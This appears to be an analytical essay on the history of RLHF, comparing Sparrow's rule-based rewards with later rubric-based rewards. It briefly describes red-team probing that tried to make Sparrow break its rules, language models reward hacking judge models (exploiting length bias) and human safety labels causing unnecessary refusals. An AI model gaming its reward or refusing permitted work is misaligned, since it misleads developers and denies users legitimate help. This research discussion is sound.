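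ChatGPT differed from InstructGPT more in behaviour than in method. OpenAI asked both models about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT replied that Columbus was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506, then described a hypothetical visit. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to refuse inappropriate requests, which the InstructGPT team had left for later work.

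Wolfe mistakenly writes that the ChatGPT "API" gained a million users in under a week. An API lets programmers connect their own software to a model, but OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a free website. The mistake obscures one of the main differences between ChatGPT and InstructGPT, which had reached people mainly through OpenAI's API and a test page for its customers.

In *The Story of RLHF*, Wolfe traces ChatGPT's development from the summarising work of 2020 through InstructGPT, "the sister model and predecessor to ChatGPT". Other sources support both connections. InstructGPT's developers say they followed the summarising work's method, and Arize AI's introduction to its podcast episode *ChatGPT and InstructGPT*, an interview with InstructGPT co-creators Long Ouyang and Ryan Lowe, calls the model ChatGPT's precursor.

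OpenAI was evidently still selling a model trained by imitation after it had worked out how to do RLHF. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* covers text-davinci-003, a model released the same week as ChatGPT. It quotes a blog post in which Scale, a data-labelling company, says that text-davinci-003 used RLHF, whereas davinci-002 had used supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model responses that had scored well.

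Lambert's history of RLHF starts earlier than Wolfe's and covers more lines of work. It begins with TAMER, which learned from people's scores of its actions, and a 2017 project in which people compared clips of software playing Atari games. By 2019 researchers were using RLHF on language models, in work with "many striking similarities" to today's. Wolfe acknowledges the 2019 work as an influence but credits the summarising and InstructGPT papers with first applying RLHF to large language models. That is right only if the 2019 models were too small to count as large.

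From there Lambert follows several applications side by side, including InstructGPT; WebGPT, which answered questions by browsing the web; GopherCite, which supported its answers with quotations; and Sparrow. Lambert leaves out LaMDA, which is reasonable in a history of reinforcement learning because Google trained it without any. Wolfe also leaves Sparrow out of the main text of *The Story of RLHF*, though it appears twice in the bibliography and he discussed it at length in the first article. This omission weakens the introduction's claim that RLHF can teach models to "cite their sources", because Sparrow did so while the summarising model and InstructGPT did not.

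## What did written rules add in Sparrow, and what became of the idea in Wolfe's later writing?

DeepMind trained Sparrow on two kinds of human judgement. People picked the responses they preferred, as with InstructGPT, and also judged whether Sparrow had broken written rules. DeepMind kept the judgements on each rule separate, whereas Google had merged its judgements of LaMDA into one safety score.

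DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) announced Sparrow as a "research model and proof of concept" on 22 September 2022, about two months before ChatGPT came out. Wolfe discusses Sparrow after ChatGPT and introduces it by saying that InstructGPT and ChatGPT had already shown what RLHF can fix, so a reader could easily mistake Sparrow for a response to ChatGPT.

### One rule at a time

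DeepMind wrote 23 rules to make Sparrow helpful, correct and harmless. Some forbid threats and insults, and others cover harmful advice. One forbids Sparrow from pretending to have a human identity. LaMDA's safety rules had no such ban. In an example DeepMind published, a user who has been asking about the International Space Station asks whether Sparrow would go to space. Sparrow replies that it is a computer program and can't go anywhere.

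DeepMind's researchers studied earlier work on harmful language and consulted experts, but they called the rules preliminary and wanted policy makers, social scientists, ethicists and affected groups to help write better ones.

Sparrow began as dialogue-prompted Chinchilla (DPC), a 70-billion-parameter model with a written prompt but no fine-tuning. To collect preferences, DeepMind asked people to choose the best of four responses to an unfinished conversation. Two responses came without evidence. For the other two, the model had written a search query and used Google's results in its answer. Because people compared both kinds together, their choices also showed when an answer needed evidence. LaMDA's crowdworkers had taught the model to search by doing searches themselves, which takes more work than choosing a response.

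The rule judgements came from adversarial probing. DeepMind gave each participant a single rule and asked them to trick Sparrow into breaking it, then to say whether they had succeeded. Wolfe describes both procedures accurately but doesn't explain why using one rule at a time should work better than asking a general question about harm.

The Sparrow paper reports that people agreed more when they judged specific rules than when they judged harm in general, with agreement scores of 0.53 and 0.37 (1 would be perfect agreement). Even with specific rules, agreement about what counted as a violation was only moderate. The specific judgements also produced a better classifier, with an AUC of 0.85 against 0.77. AUC is the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen violation as more likely to be a violation than a randomly chosen acceptable response, so guessing would score 0.5.

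### Two reward models and eight drafts

DeepMind trained one reward model on the preferences and another on the rule judgements. The second is a single classifier for all 23 rules. It takes the conversation and the text of a rule as input and estimates whether Sparrow followed that rule, so a developer can check a different rule by changing the text.

Both reward models then scored Sparrow's responses during reinforcement learning. The algorithm, advantage actor-critic (A2C), also trains a predictor, the critic, to estimate the expected score at each point. It makes responses more likely if they score above the estimate and less likely if they score below it. DeepMind also used self-play, in which Sparrow wrote the user's side of conversations as well as its own. Each new message extended a conversation that could serve as the starting point for later training. Wolfe says this improved performance.

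The reward models had another use after training. Sparrow could write eight responses, score them all and show only the best. Wolfe describes this as choosing a response with a high preference score and a low chance of breaking a rule, and warns that it makes each reply more expensive. The formula combines the two like this:

score = σ(preference − average preference) × (rule₁ × rule₂ × … × ruleₙ)^(1/n)

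The first part uses the same σ as InstructGPT's loss, so an average response gets 0.5. The second is the geometric mean of the n rule scores, where a score near 1 means Sparrow probably followed the rule.

In an invented example with two rules, one response is one point above average on preference, which gives 0.73, but its rule scores are 0.9 and 0.4. Multiplying 0.73 by the geometric mean of the rule scores, 0.6, gives about 0.44. A second, safer response is only average on preference, which gives 0.5, but it scores 0.95 on both rules and wins narrowly with about 0.48.

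The result depends on how many rules there are. If all 23 go into the mean, and the popular response scores 0.95 on 22 of them and 0.4 on the last, its total rises to 0.67 and it wins easily. It would still win if it scored 0.01 on the last rule, meaning the classifier was almost certain of a violation. One bad score lowers a geometric mean less as the number of rules grows. LaMDA's fixed safety threshold did not have this problem.

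### What the 78% and the 8% measure

Wolfe reports that Sparrow gave plausible answers with supporting evidence 78% of the time, and that people who tried to make it break the rules succeeded in 8% of cases.

The 78% covers only factual questions that Sparrow answered with evidence, so it leaves out any that it answered without searching. DeepMind's announcement is also unclear about this, because it gives the figure for any time someone asks "a factual question". The figure doesn't measure accuracy either. DeepMind found correctness hard to verify even for experts, so it asked participants whether an answer was plausible and supported by the evidence. A plausible answer based on a mistaken web page would pass.

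This result is the "solid evidence" that Wolfe cites for RLHF. But reranking alone, with no fine-tuning of the model that wrote the responses, reached 71%. The reranker learned from human preferences, so the 71% does support human feedback, but fine-tuning the policy added only seven points. Wolfe credits that part of RLHF with teaching Sparrow to search, writing that DPC was never taught to use search and had to learn during alignment. However, a model without fine-tuning could hardly have reached 71% unless it could already use search results.

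The 8% violation rate is a real improvement, since DeepMind says its original dialogue model broke the rules roughly three times as often. But it is an average, and Sparrow showed no improvement on five rules. Wolfe writes that "users" can get Sparrow to break the rules only 8% of the time, but the figure comes from study participants who were each trying to make it break one particular rule. A user who kept trying would be more likely to succeed. If every attempt had an independent 8% chance, ten attempts would produce at least one violation 57% of the time.

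### Biases that the rules missed

Wolfe doesn't mention that reinforcement learning made some of Sparrow's measured social biases worse. On Winogender, a set of sentences that tests whether a model associates occupations with a gender, Sparrow's bias score rose from 0.06 to 0.10. The abstract of the Sparrow paper says that a model can learn to follow the rules and still show such biases.

That is unsurprising given how DeepMind collected its data. A participant sees one conversation and decides whether Sparrow broke a rule in it. Calling a nurse "she" breaks no rule. The bias appears only when someone counts the pronouns over hundreds of responses, which people judging single conversations can't do. More probing of the same kind would probably not have found it.

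The omission matters because *Specialized LLMs* says in its takeaways that alignment can correct racist comments. That may be true of openly racist remarks, which a rater can spot, but Sparrow is evidence that the same training can leave a statistical bias unchanged or make it slightly worse.

### Wolfe's case against preferences

On 16 February 2026 Wolfe published *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, an article about training models against itemised lists of criteria. By then, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards had driven much of the recent progress in reasoning models. This method replaces the learned reward model with a fixed check, such as whether a program passes a set of tests or a mathematical answer matches the known solution. These checks are harder to exploit than a reward model, so developers can train for longer before the model learns to exploit them. But no such check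 exists for a short story or a piece of medical advice.

The usual method for such tasks is RLHF, and Wolfe is now much more critical of it. As he had already acknowledged, it needs a large volume of preference data. It gives developers little control over particular qualities, because each preference reduces everything about a response to one choice. The reward model may also learn to reward superficial features, such as length or formatting, which the language model can then exploit. Wolfe's earlier list of RLHF's problems did not include this last one.

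Wolfe's alternative is a rubric, a list of criteria that another language model uses to judge a response. The first method he covers comes from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2026). For each question, a language model reads an expert's reference answer and writes between 7 and 20 criteria. It labels each one essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall (0.9). A judge model then marks each criterion as met or not met. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria.

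Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood-pressure tablets. The criteria and responses here are invented, and the list is shorter than a real one.

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential: warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 1.0 | met | not met |
| Important: asks which tablets the person takes | 0.7 | not met | met |
| Optional: is brief | 0.3 | met | met |
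| Pitfall: avoids suggesting that the person stop the tablets | 0.9 | met | met |
| Reward | | 0.76 | 0.66 |

Response B leaves out the fact the person most needed and still gets 0.66. Yet the instructions for writing rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* define an essential criterion as one whose omission "invalidates the response". A weighted average can't invalidate a response over one omission, for much the same reason that Sparrow's geometric mean can't. Wolfe describes a fix from a later system called Rubicon, where failing a critical criterion cancels the reward from all the others, which is similar to LaMDA's threshold.

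Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric at once and asking for a single score. This worked slightly but consistently better, but made it harder to see what the reward depended on. Compared with judges that simply rated responses on a scale, they report relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

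Wolfe notes that gains in the main experiments were only marginal over a judge given the reference answer, and that rubrics written without reference answers worked noticeably worse. So the method still depends on experts, who now write answers instead of ranking them. Generic rubrics, which use the same criteria for every question, also did poorly.

A model trained with rubrics can still exploit any weaknesses in the judge model, such as a bias toward long answers. Wolfe calls this reward hacking one of the biggest risks of the method. Rubicon's developers looked through responses with suspiciously high rewards, listed the tricks they found and wrote a rubric against them, which let them train for much longer.

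Wolfe presents rubrics mainly as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without verifiable answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey from June 2026, reports that some developers now also add them in mathematics, to penalise bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. In one experiment it covers, a mixture of verifiable and rubric rewards worked better than either alone.

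### Where Sparrow went

Wolfe says that using rubrics for reinforcement learning is not new, and traces the idea to two safety training methods, Constitutional AI and Deliberative Alignment. In both, developers write a list of criteria and a language model applies it, so they don't have to collect new human data whenever the criteria change. Wolfe calls such a list "basically a safety rubric". That description would also fit Sparrow's rules, but neither the article nor its 17-item bibliography mentions Sparrow.

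Wolfe's own sources do mention Sparrow. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) says that Sparrow's division of harmlessness into areas "has some commonality" with its principles. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI paper that Wolfe quotes and summarises, calls Sparrow the RLHF research "most related to our work" and compares its own use of separate rules to Sparrow's. Sparrow also shares a researcher with deliberative alignment, the second of Wolfe's origins. Amelia Glaese is named first on the Sparrow paper and last on the Deliberative Alignment paper, which appears in the references of *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026).

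Wolfe's version is defensible because the advance that interests him is replacing human judges with a language model, which Sparrow didn't do. Its rule judgements came from people, who annotated more than 14,000 conversations by Mu and colleagues' count. For Constitutional AI, Anthropic used about ten written principles and no human labels for harmfulness. Bai and colleagues say one of their motives was to avoid collecting new labels each time they changed the objective.

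In structure, though, a rubric is closer to Sparrow. For Constitutional AI, a model chose the better of two responses according to a principle. Anthropic then trained a preference model on those choices, which gave one overall score instead of a score for each principle. Sparrow's developers scored each rule separately and combined the results, as a judge does when marking a rubric criterion by criterion. Wolfe's history is right about who automated the judging but leaves out Sparrow as an earlier example of a reward built from separate scores.

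OpenAI's method has both features. Mu and colleagues broke their safety policy into yes-or-no statements, such as whether a response contains an apology or judgemental language. A language model estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and a weighted sum of these estimates is added to the usual helpfulness score during reinforcement learning. The researchers labelled only 518 responses by hand. On a combined measure of safety and usefulness, their model scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human safety judgements. A model trained without safety data scored 95.8, so the human judgements had lowered the combined score, mainly by causing unnecessary refusals.

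Wolfe considers collecting preferences on each criterion separately, but objects that this "requires training (and maintaining) separate reward models per criterion" as well as more data. DeepMind avoided the first problem in Sparrow by using a single classifier for 23 criteria and including the relevant criterion in its input. Wolfe is discussing preferences between responses, while Sparrow's participants gave yes-or-no verdicts on rules, but a developer could also give a preference-based reward model the criterion as input.

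The second half of the objection is correct. People had to probe Sparrow on its rules, and although the classifier could read a new rule, DeepMind would have needed more human judgements to know whether it applied that rule correctly. A rubric judge also reads the criterion as text, but it is a general-purpose model that needs no training on that criterion. This works only if the judge is accurate enough. When Mu and colleagues tested graders of four sizes against their own labels, the smallest matched the labels 44% of the time and the largest 94%.
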